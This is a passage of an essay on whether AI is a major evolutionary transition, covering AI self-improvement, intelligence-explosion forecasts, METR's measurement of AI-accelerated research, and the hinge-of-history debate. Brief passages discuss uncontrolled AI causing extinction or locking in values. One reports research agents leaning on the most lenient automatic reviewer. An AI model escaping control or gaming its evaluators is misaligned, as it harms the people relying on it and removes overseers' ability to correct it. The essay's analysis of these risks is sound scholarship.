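Earlier changes rank above AI on *irreversibility*. Oxygen has stayed in the air for more than two billion years, and nucleated cells have survived several mass extinctions. Present AI would not survive a long power cut, and it depends on chip factories, mines and repair crews, which all depend on people. But AI could have permanent effects even if it did not last. For example, it could cause human extinction and then break down for lack of spare parts.

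The rise of oxygen and the origin of the nucleated cell have so far mattered far more than AI, which has changed little outside human affairs. Whether AI comes to matter more depends on what it might do later, above all whether it spreads beyond Earth and improves itself.

### Yudkowsky's protected level and Hanson's growth record

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated self-improvement with Robin Hanson on a blog they shared, in *Whence Your Abstractions?* and other posts. Yudkowsky distinguished the things that improve from the process that improves them. Cats, for example, are a product of natural selection but did not improve it. A cat learns during its life, but nearly all of what it learns is lost when it dies.

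In the same way, people have invented farming, science and computers using brains much like those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected" level because these inventions had not rewritten it. Sex did alter how natural selection works, and writing and science did alter how people think, but he considered these changes small compared with the brain. An AI that understood and rewrote its own design would have no protected level. He called such self-rewriting a break with the entire past since the first replicator.

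Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If someone pushes it at a steady metre per second, it goes ten metres in ten seconds. But suppose its speed in metres per second always equals its distance from the start in metres. If it begins one metre away, it will be 22 kilometres away after ten seconds.

Self-improvement does not necessarily lead to unlimited gains. If each improvement led to another half as large, an initial gain of one unit would lead to a total of only two. If each led to another nine-tenths as large, the total would be ten. If this ratio is constant, the total has no limit only when each gain is at least as large as the one before. Yudkowsky accepted that there was such a threshold, and expected AI to improve little below it and extremely fast above it. He thought machines could cross it partly because natural selection had produced humans without needing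 exponentially more time for each step. That comparison is loose, because evolving slightly more intelligent apes is very different from designing slightly better software.

If changes to the way improvements are made matter most, Hanson reasoned, the origin of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. But in his estimates of economic growth, all three speed-ups are of similar size. He also doubted that writing could explain the speed-up from farming, or science the one from industry. Farming probably led to writing, since few early farmers could read and the texts did little to help them grow crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson suspected that industry needed networks of specialists, which became possible only once the economy was large and dense enough.

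Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been thinking of farming, and that population was the wrong thing to measure. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but burns 10 per cent more energy might replace the old kind. The same number of deer would then feed fewer wolves, so the population would fall even though evolution had improved the wolf. He would have preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones.

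The reply weakens Hanson's test, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory without one, because nobody has measured the speed of adaptation across the whole history of life. Hanson asked why a future change in the improving process should speed things up if such changes had no clear connection with past speed-ups. He later argued more generally, in *Foom Debate, Again*, that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the past few million years, but only three times did growth suddenly become much faster and stay that way. The ability to redesign minds is one more factor, so it probably won't cause a fourth jump unless there is a special reason to think it will.

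Three past cases can't rule out the special reason Yudkowsky offered, but they do show that a new kind of feedback doesn't automatically produce an explosion. Hanson also pointed out that an AI able to change itself may not know which changes would help, which is the same problem people who can edit genes have.

The size of a cause is a poor guide to the size of its effects. AI Impacts reports Hanson's view that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than from a clear difference in its architecture. If so, a few unremarkable changes led to cities and spacecraft, and small improvements from one AI model to the next would not be a good reason to dismiss AI.

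### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a more limited claim than Yudkowsky's, that AI will probably bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. In this version, people walk on the Moon in 1929, and the Manhattan Project takes three months to produce the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum.

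People would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their argument starts from research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. For AI, they estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. AI contributes little at first, but once it matches total human effort, the next year's growth would far exceed anything people could add.

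Discoveries increase more slowly than the number of researchers, because researchers duplicate work and the easy ideas run out. The argument can still hold when this effect is large. Suppose doubling the rate of progress takes ten times the effort. Making progress ten times faster would then take about 2,100 times the effort. Effort growing 25-fold a year would reach that level in less than two and a half years.

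Slow steps are a more serious obstacle. If trials that nobody can hurry take a fifth of the time needed to develop a drug, even instant thinking makes the whole process only five times faster. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if such steps take at most a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development least.

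Even if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, it would not clearly matter more than industry did. That would be a tenfold acceleration, whereas Hanson estimates that industry made the economy grow about 140 times faster than it had under farming. The comparison is rough, because technological progress and economic output are different quantities. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that their phrase "a century in a decade" may be an understatement, in which case a better comparison would be the past thousand years, including the printing press, democracy and the scientific method.

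### The case for a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI marks a break in history. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which they consider both normal and transformative. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors saw large gains only about forty years later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the new motors.

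Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People today control far more of their surroundings than people did ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. Agüera y Arcas observes in the Harvard Gazette that nobody could transplant an organ or go to the Moon alone. A machine that beat everyone at reasoning might therefore still lack the means to do much. But AI systems can use tools too, and thousands of copies can work together.

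Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that daily life will change next year, but it has little bearing on how much AI will matter on an evolutionary scale, where forty years is less than half a millimetre of the marathon. The relevant part of the argument is its prediction that AI will remain a tool, with people deciding what it does. If that holds, AI belongs with electricity, as a late part of the industrial age.

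Several heads of AI companies disagree. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as saying in 2026 that we are already in the singularity. Both run companies that profit when investors believe this. Axios notes that people still choose research goals and check results, and that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take much longer to transform life outside them.

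### AI at work on AI

There is now some direct evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

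The figure has weaknesses. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration shows clearly only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

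Even with these doubts, the result is the best evidence so far for a weak form of the feedback Yudkowsky described. AI now does part of the work of improving AI, but people still direct that work, in a large company with enormous computing resources. The debate in 2008 was partly about whether a small project could take over the world within days, and nothing like that has happened. A doubling is also far smaller than the jumps in Hanson's growth record, and would become comparable only if it led to further doublings. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

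The tasks AI can complete have become much longer since 2022. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives METR's estimates of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. The estimates rise from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, doubling roughly every four or five months. But long tasks are not always open-ended, and AI does worse when nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like.

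Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

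AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Narayanan and Kapoor named after their essay, reached a similar conclusion. Its article *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment that avoided this problem. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days for each, and the papers' original authors reviewed the results. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but both of their papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents kept following unpromising ideas and gave too much weight to the most lenient of their automatic reviewers.

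These failures concern particular models, and newer ones may do better, but they still can't be relied on to do an employee's work. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

Mathematics looks very different. According to Axios, OpenAI says its Astra model has solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That fits the uneven acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted, because proofs need no laboratory and computers can check those written in a suitable language.

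AI research needs experiments, and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. A person could therefore accept OpenAI's account of these results and still doubt that AI will soon redesign itself without help.

None of this evidence can show whether AI will bring a change as large as those brought by oxygen or the nucleated cell. It bears mainly on whether AI can improve itself, and the faster progress that METR studied covers only one year. AI systems that ran their own mines, power stations and chip factories would be evidence that AI could last without people, and a probe that could build another from asteroid material would be evidence that it could spread. Neither exists, but their absence is weak evidence against a large change, because nucleated cells had existed for about a billion years before they transformed the living world.

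## Does the future depend on what is done now more than at other times?

Even if AI brings a large change, people alive today can affect what follows only if they can steer it. Derek Parfit thought they could, and that more depended on it than on anything earlier generations had done. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because people would soon be able to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy.

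Parfit went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans could found a civilisation that filled the galaxy and lasted for billions of years, and this might be the critical period in the history of the universe. MacAskill points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. EA Forum's *Hinge of history* names Karnofsky and the philosopher Toby Ord among those who have since endorsed it.

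### Two reasons to expect a hinge

MacAskill describes two views that could support Parfit. One is that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. People have been able to destroy themselves since they invented nuclear weapons, and engineered viruses may soon give them another way. On this view, the danger should pass within a few centuries, once people learn to control these technologies or spread to other planets. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at about one in six. He attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to AI that people fail to control.

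The other view is that some technology will let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history, which is called *value lock-in*. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expect that technology to be AI far more intelligent than people. The AI's goals, or those of the people who controlled it, would then determine what happens on every planet it could reach. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019) quotes an older version by C. S. Lewis, who imagined the people of one age, perhaps the hundredth century AD, using eugenics and scientific education to make their descendants whatever they pleased. Later generations would have less power than these ancestors, however good their own machines were.

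A high risk of extinction now would not be enough to make Parfit right. If the risk will be even higher in 500 years, that later time may matter more. If the risk stays high forever, humanity will probably die out before it has much of a future. And if nobody can reduce the risk, the present is dangerous but not influential.

People who want to improve the distant future can either act now or leave money to successors who share their aims, so MacAskill's measure of influentialness counts direct spending but not investment. At 5 per cent interest, a fund would grow to 17,000 times its original size in 200 years. Spending it today therefore needs a strong justification, such as living at the hinge of history.

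### A one-in-a-million chance

MacAskill's first argument against the hinge claim concerns its *prior*, the probability to assign it before looking at the evidence. In 2019 he supposed that civilisation had a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. That chance alone makes its expected future 100 million years, or a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million.

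In his later paper, he counts people instead. If humans settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people might still be to come. The chance that we are among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that what we see around us, such as nuclear weapons and rapidly improving AI, is 1,000 times likelier at the most influential time in history than at other times. A prior of one in a million then rises to only about 0.1 per cent. But someone who thinks early times are more likely to be the most influential might start at one in 100. Their odds would rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability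 of 91 per cent.

| Prior | Evidence 3 times likelier at the hinge | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 98% |

MacAskill doubts that the evidence is anywhere near 1,000 times more likely if the present is the hinge of history than if it isn't. A medical trial that just reaches statistical significance favours its hypothesis by a factor of about three, and the arguments that this is the hinge are informal and mostly about the future. People in other periods could also have made a good case for their own. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, urged him to conquer the rival states at "the one moment in ten thousand ages". If even one of the past hundred centuries would have looked like the hinge to thoughtful people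 living in it, the real hinge can be at most 100 times more likely to look like one than other centuries are.

MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy", which is a stronger objection than calling it unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but seeing one gives no reason to doubt that the pack was shuffled. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, suit by suit, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect their own reasoning, especially if they already wanted the world to worry more about extinction. In 2019 MacAskill put the chance that we live at the most influential time between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and called the figures very unstable.

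### Should early times get a head start?

In a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post, Ord argued against starting from the assumption that every century is equally likely to be decisive. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, and if one of them happens early, no later century can be decisive.

Suppose every century has the same unknown chance of a decisive event. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if *n* centuries have passed without one, the chance in the next century is 1/(*n* + 2). Ord took *Homo sapiens* to be 2,000 centuries old, which gives about one in 2,000. He then argued for counting lives instead of years. Roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure the coming century is about a twentieth of human history. That raises the chance to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent under a variant of the rule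 that Ord prefers.

MacAskill answered that the result depends on whether the counting begins with our species, the first mammals, the first computers or something else. The rule also gives strange answers to other questions, such as who will be the strongest person ever to live. The first person would have had to think it 50 per cent likely that nobody would ever be stronger, even knowing that billions of people would follow. If there were only ever three people, the rule would give them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the strongest. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the strongest.

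Ord said he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He admitted a more awkward problem, which is that the rule implies a decisive event should almost certainly have happened already. It gives only about a one in 2,000 chance of 2,000 centuries passing without one.

They were also estimating different things. Ord's figure is the chance that a decisive event happens soon, whether or not anyone can influence it, while MacAskill wanted the chance that we are better placed to do good than anyone else. The figure of 5 per cent is hard to defend as an estimate of either. But Ord's more general point, that earlier people should get more weight, holds because extinction and lock-in prevent later hinges. MacAskill agreed, though neither has shown how much more weight earlier people should get.

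Mogensen found a different fault, in how the argument handles averages. Suppose civilisation is equally likely to last ten centuries or ten million, so that its average length is about five million centuries. The chance that this century is the most influential is one in ten if civilisation is short and one in ten million if it is long. These average out at about 5 per cent, not one in five million. Mogensen applies the same reasoning to people. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation is the last, the chance that we are among the million most influential people now alive or yet to be born is at least one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

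MacAskill has since corrected his 2019 wording, and now takes the hinge claim to mean both that we are among the most influential people and that an enormous number of people will follow us. Mogensen objects that this changes the subject. Parfit called our time the hinge of history partly because humanity might not survive it, but under MacAskill's new definition, if humanity died out next year, we could not have been living at the hinge.

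Mogensen is right about both the arithmetic and Parfit, but nearly all of the extra probability comes from futures that end soon, in which there is little for anyone to influence. The prior probability that we can shape a vast future remains very low unless early people have some advantage.

### The doomsday argument

If we are random members of the whole human race, we can also estimate how long humanity will last. The astrophysicist Richard Gott is known for one version of this *doomsday argument*. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If you are equally likely to be anywhere in the full sequence of human births, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are not in the first 5 per cent, in which case fewer than two trillion people will ever live. There is also an even chance that no more people will be born after us than have been born so far. Ord noted that this version leads to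 the same kind of prior as his own.

MacAskill avoids the doomsday argument's conclusion by adding the *self-indication assumption*, which treats your own existence as evidence that many people exist. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is equally likely, at first, to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. Your chance of being the hundred-billionth person is 1,000 times greater if the total is small, which is why the doomsday argument favours a small total. The self-indication assumption makes the large total 1,000 times more likely than the small one before you consider your place in the sequence, so the two effects cancel out. MacAskill adds that one can reject the doomsday argument this way and still ask whether the first 100 billion people have unusual influence.

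Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that most of the improbability MacAskill attributed to living in the hinge century comes instead from living so early in a vast history. If humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, being among its first 100 billion members is already astonishing. Shlegeris took about a tenth of those people to be alive now, so living in the hinge century as well would be only ten times as surprising as living so early.

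On this reasoning, a person who refuses to believe in such coincidences should conclude that we aren't early, because either humanity has a short future or we live in a computer simulation of its early days. Shlegeris still thought that people who really were early would plausibly have a lot of influence. A single disaster could kill everyone while they all live on one planet, but could not reach a civilisation spread across distant galaxies. He added that the principle counts equally against saving, because if money can grow for thousands of years, early people have extraordinary power to help later ones, which would also make them special.

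Shlegeris's reply considerably weakens the one-in-a-million prior, but it doesn't single out our century. If the population stayed at about ten billion and people lived for about a century, the next ten centuries would add another 100 billion people, who would all be extremely early too.

### Is any view of the future ordinary?

Karnofsky argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that people who find the hinge claim too strange should find more modest views strange too. He was sceptical of the claim for years, mainly because it seemed suspicious that we should live at such a special time. He then drew a timeline of the galaxy, from its lifeless beginning to the point where our descendants, or our machines, might have settled all of it. Settling the galaxy at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft would take about 1.4 billion years, which he thinks is probably a large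 overestimate, and the settlements could last for tens of billions more. He thinks AI could make it possible to start settling the galaxy this century.

A more cautious person might say that widespread settlement of the galaxy is another 100,000 years away, and that many civilisations will rise and fall before then. On Karnofsky's timeline, that delay is less than one pixel wide. Either way, we live at the very start of the short period in which the galaxy goes from almost empty to widely inhabited.

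People may never settle around other stars. Settlements there might not be able to survive, or people might die out or choose to stay at home. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of such outcomes above 50 per cent, but he doesn't see how anyone could be nearly certain of them without remarkable confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of people not yet born. He interprets the empty sky as a sign that the improbable steps are behind us, much as Carter interpreted our late arrival.

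Karnofsky's argument is stronger against the cautious view than against the sceptical one. If people never leave the solar system, nothing on the timeline makes our era special, and he has shown only that it would be rash to be sure they never will. The era he identifies is also very long. If each of the 1,000 centuries in 100,000 years is equally likely to be the decisive one, ours has a one in 1,000 chance. That is still a much higher starting probability than one in a million. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if ours is the decisive century than if it is not would raise it to about 50 per cent.

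MacAskill himself thinks the best argument that the future depends unusually heavily on what is done now is that the economy is growing much faster than it can for long. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, they are more likely to make one during fast growth, when they are inventing things quickly. He also accepts that living on one planet makes people unusually influential. A given sum is a larger share of all wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread over many stars, and a message can reach nearly anyone almost instantly.

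But both conditions could last for centuries or millennia, so they don't show that people today have more influence over the future than people in 2300 will. Rapid change may even reduce the influence of those who plan far ahead, because nobody can make a reliable 200-year plan when technology keeps changing.

### Will the danger pass?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that the risk of extinction is only temporarily high. If the risk stays high, humanity gains less by surviving this century, because it won't last long afterward. This contradicts the common assumption that reducing the risk does more good when the risk is higher.

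A simple model shows how the two effects balance. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. If people survive this century, they can expect 1/*r* centuries in total, including this one, which are worth *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*, so the expected gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

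Because the level of risk cancels out of the calculation, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was one in six or one in a thousand. That would be an enormous achievement by ordinary standards, but it would not determine the future of a galaxy.

Reducing risk this century matters far more if the danger is about to end. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six this century and then falls to one in a million per century. If humanity survived this century, it could expect to last another million, so halving the present risk would add about 83,000 centuries to its expected future. If the risk stayed at one in six for 50 centuries before falling to the same level, halving it this century would add fewer than 12, because humanity would probably die out before the risk fell.

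Parfit's argument therefore works only if the risk falls both soon and very far, which Thorstad doubts. Parfit suggested spreading to other planets, but that would mainly protect against natural disasters such as asteroids, which are a small part of the danger. MacAskill puts the chance of a major asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million a year. He thinks an AI that could kill everyone on one planet could do so on two without much more difficulty. Wiser governments or better-controlled AI might reduce the risk, but nobody has shown that they could bring it down to one in a million per century and keep it there. The lock-in argument has the same weakness, because fixed values last only as long as someone or something holds them.

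Thorstad's objection also weakens the argument for a tiny prior. MacAskill gets his very small numbers by assuming an immense future, which is possible only if the risk becomes minute. For civilisation to have even a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, the risk must average around one in a billion per century. If the risk today is one in 1,000, let alone one in six, the present is far more dangerous than nearly all of that future. If the risk never falls, there will be fewer later people who might be more influential than us, but less will depend on what we do.

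### Will later generations do better?

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge claim is that influence has been rising and will probably keep rising. He thinks the main reason is that people have learned more. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that piles of straw could produce mice. Most of them also considered slavery natural. MacAskill thinks someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to pass their money on to us.

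MacAskill thinks the same is true, less clearly, of 1920 and 1970. Scientists worked out nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, which asks how to value lives that might or might not come into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. There must be more such discoveries to come, so people in later centuries should be able to see our mistakes as clearly as we see those of 1600. He concludes that the most influential people are probably not yet born.

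One reader of the 2019 post disputed its account of the history, pointing out that Alan Turing and I. J. Good had discussed the possibility of very powerful machines decades before most people took it seriously, and that engineered plagues were a serious worry by the early twentieth century. The reader also observed that the first people to work on a problem often achieve much more than those who join later. For example, founding a field of research does more good than making an existing one 1 per cent larger. Someone in 1600 might have done a great deal for us by supporting the early growth of science, even without knowing about nuclear winter.

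Mogensen is not convinced that there is a trend. MacAskill compares us with several earlier periods but says little about whether those periods were more influential than even earlier ones. The argument also depends on separating spending from investment, but the line between them is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping a society's values through religion as direct spending. In everyday language, anything done for the sake of the distant future is an investment.

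Even if direct spending really can achieve more over time, that would not show that saving is better. Suppose spending and investing have always done equal good, and the good each does doubles every century. A person who looked only at spending would see a steady rise and decide to wait, although waiting had never had any advantage.

The argument from knowledge is convincing about 1600, when almost nobody could have known what would help. It is weaker for the next few decades, when knowledge may grow only modestly while some opportunities disappear. It also assumes that later people will be able to act. After an extinction, nobody would be left to use the improved knowledge, and after a lock-in, people might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to change it. MacAskill treats the chance of such an event as a separate reason not to wait. Someone could therefore reject the hinge claim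 and still have good reason to act now.

### MacAskill changes his mind

In 2025 MacAskill said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had reconsidered. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an explosion of further progress. He and Moorhouse had just published their argument that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

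MacAskill's earlier scepticism had relied on what forecasters call the *outside view*, the assumption that our time is probably not special and that broad trends will continue. The *inside view* starts from how a particular process works. In early 2020, for instance, little in recent history suggested that daily life was about to be disrupted, but anyone who took the coronavirus's exponential spread seriously could see that it would be. MacAskill had been comparing the two approaches for several years and thought the inside view had done better on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI, though he regretted not having kept a formal score.

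He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented how fast computing power and algorithms were improving. One argument for singling out the next five to ten years is that investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. Such a rise can happen only once, so progress should be unusually fast while it lasts.

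MacAskill acknowledged that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did not share many of these views. Their disagreement now counts for less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one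 of the prize problems, with a computer-checked proof.

Superforecasters have also begun to raise their estimates of AI's importance. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from that spring on how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale that puts electricity at 8, farming at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, almost level with the experts' 8.06. They gave AI an 8.5 per cent chance of reaching 10.

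These results weaken one of MacAskill's original arguments, that people who think they see a turning point are probably reasoning badly. Those who predicted fast progress in AI were reasoning better than most. But they were right about test scores and revenue over a year or two, which are much easier to predict than what will matter in a million years. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve quickly, which has proved correct, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which it has not yet done. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment or economic output by now.

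Even if AI does transform the world soon, the hinge claim holds only if the change has permanent effects that people now could alter. They would also need to know which of their actions would make things better. The first farmers, for example, had no idea where farming would lead, though it was one of the largest changes in human history. People now would also need to have better opportunities than anyone after them.

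The arrival date matters most to the choice between acting now and saving. A fund earning 5 per cent a year grows 17,000-fold over 200 years, which could make up for many missed opportunities, but it grows by only 63 per cent over ten years. If AI might determine the course of the future within a decade, we should compare ourselves with the people who will be making decisions in 2036. They will know more about AI than we do, but they may no longer have some of the choices we have now.

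## How might future observers judge the present?

By 2036, people will know whether today's forecasts about AI were right. Observers in the distant future could know far more about what our time led to, but they would have much less evidence of what it was like. Different observers would also look for different things. Geologists would look for a boundary in the rocks, historians would ask which of our choices mattered, moral critics would ask which were wrong, and our distant descendants would look for the origins of their own world.

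### A layer a few centimetres thick

Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked how we would know if another species had built an industrial civilisation on Earth millions of years before us. They named the idea after the intelligent reptiles in an episode of *Doctor Who*, and they strongly doubt that such a civilisation existed. But the traces we should look for are also the ones we are likely to leave.

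Bones and buildings would be poor evidence of our civilisation. All the dinosaurs that ever lived left only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons, so a species as young as ours might leave none that anyone finds. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface, and erosion eventually removes most of what is on land. The oldest large stretch of exposed ground, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would probably not find objects or skeletons from a civilisation more than about four million years old.

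The geologist Jan Zalasiewicz is more hopeful that traces of cities will survive. In *The Earth After Us* (2008), he argued that mud could bury and preserve parts of cities on sinking coastal plains, such as New Orleans, while erosion would destroy cities on rising ground. Future geologists would still have to dig in the right place to find the remains.

Chemical traces are easier to find because they spread across the whole planet, but they would form a very thin layer. Deep-sea sediment builds up by at most a few centimetres every thousand years. At three centimetres per thousand years, the 300 years of industry so far would have left nine millimetres of sediment. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) similarly says that all our pollution would fit within one centimetre. Burrowing animals would mix this layer with the mud above and below, so Schmidt and Frank expect the final layer to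 be a few centimetres thick.

Coal, oil and gas come from ancient organisms, whose carbon had a smaller share of the heavy form, carbon-13, than the carbon in seawater and rock. Burning these fuels has lowered the share of carbon-13 in the air and surface ocean by about one part in a thousand. Fertiliser has changed the balance of nitrogen isotopes even in remote lakes. Mines and factories now release more lead, chromium, platinum and gold than natural sources do, so sediment near coasts should contain more of these metals.

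Synthetic chemicals would be stronger evidence of industry. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, but living things nearly always make only one, while factories often make both. An even mixture in ancient mud could therefore be a sign of manufacturing, although some natural molecules, such as amino acids, also turn into an even mixture as they age. Plastic may last a very long time on the seabed, away from sunlight, but nobody knows whether it would survive for millions of years.

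| Trace | Could it last for tens of millions of years? | Could nature produce something similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Less carbon-13 | Yes | Yes |
| Extra metals in sediment | Yes | Yes |
| Plastics and other synthetic compounds | Perhaps | Mostly not |
| Plutonium-239 from bomb tests | No | Hardly at all |
| Plutonium-244 | Yes, if bombs spread enough of it | Only in exploding stars |
| Extinctions and species in new places | Yes, as fossils | Yes |

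Most of the plutonium from bomb tests is plutonium-239, half of which decays every 24,000 years. After a million years, less than a trillionth of it would be left. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 81 million years, so more than 60 per cent would remain after 56 million years. Schmidt and Frank suggest that a nuclear war might leave enough plutonium-244 to detect.

Even a geologist who found the layer might not realise that a civilisation had caused it. About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a huge amount of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps in less than 5,000 years. One likely cause is magma that baked rocks rich in organic matter. Temperatures rose by 5 to 7°C, carbon-13 fell by more than three parts in a thousand, and several metals became more common in sediment. Between 30 and 50 per cent of one group of tiny seabed organisms died out. Nearly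 all the known changes went in the same direction as today's and were similar in size.

Today's changes seem much faster, but speed is hard to measure in old rocks. Sediment that formed over a few centuries often looks the same as sediment from a few thousand years. Schmidt and Frank also warn against proposing a lost civilisation just because other explanations have failed, since one could invent a civilisation to fit almost any evidence.

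The thickness of the layer would also be a poor measure of how successful its makers had been. A civilisation would probably have to stop burning fossil fuels and scattering waste to last for a long time, and it would then leave fainter traces each century. So a society that destroyed itself in a nuclear war might be easier to detect than one that lived comfortably on solar energy for a million years.

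### Why geologists voted against the Anthropocene

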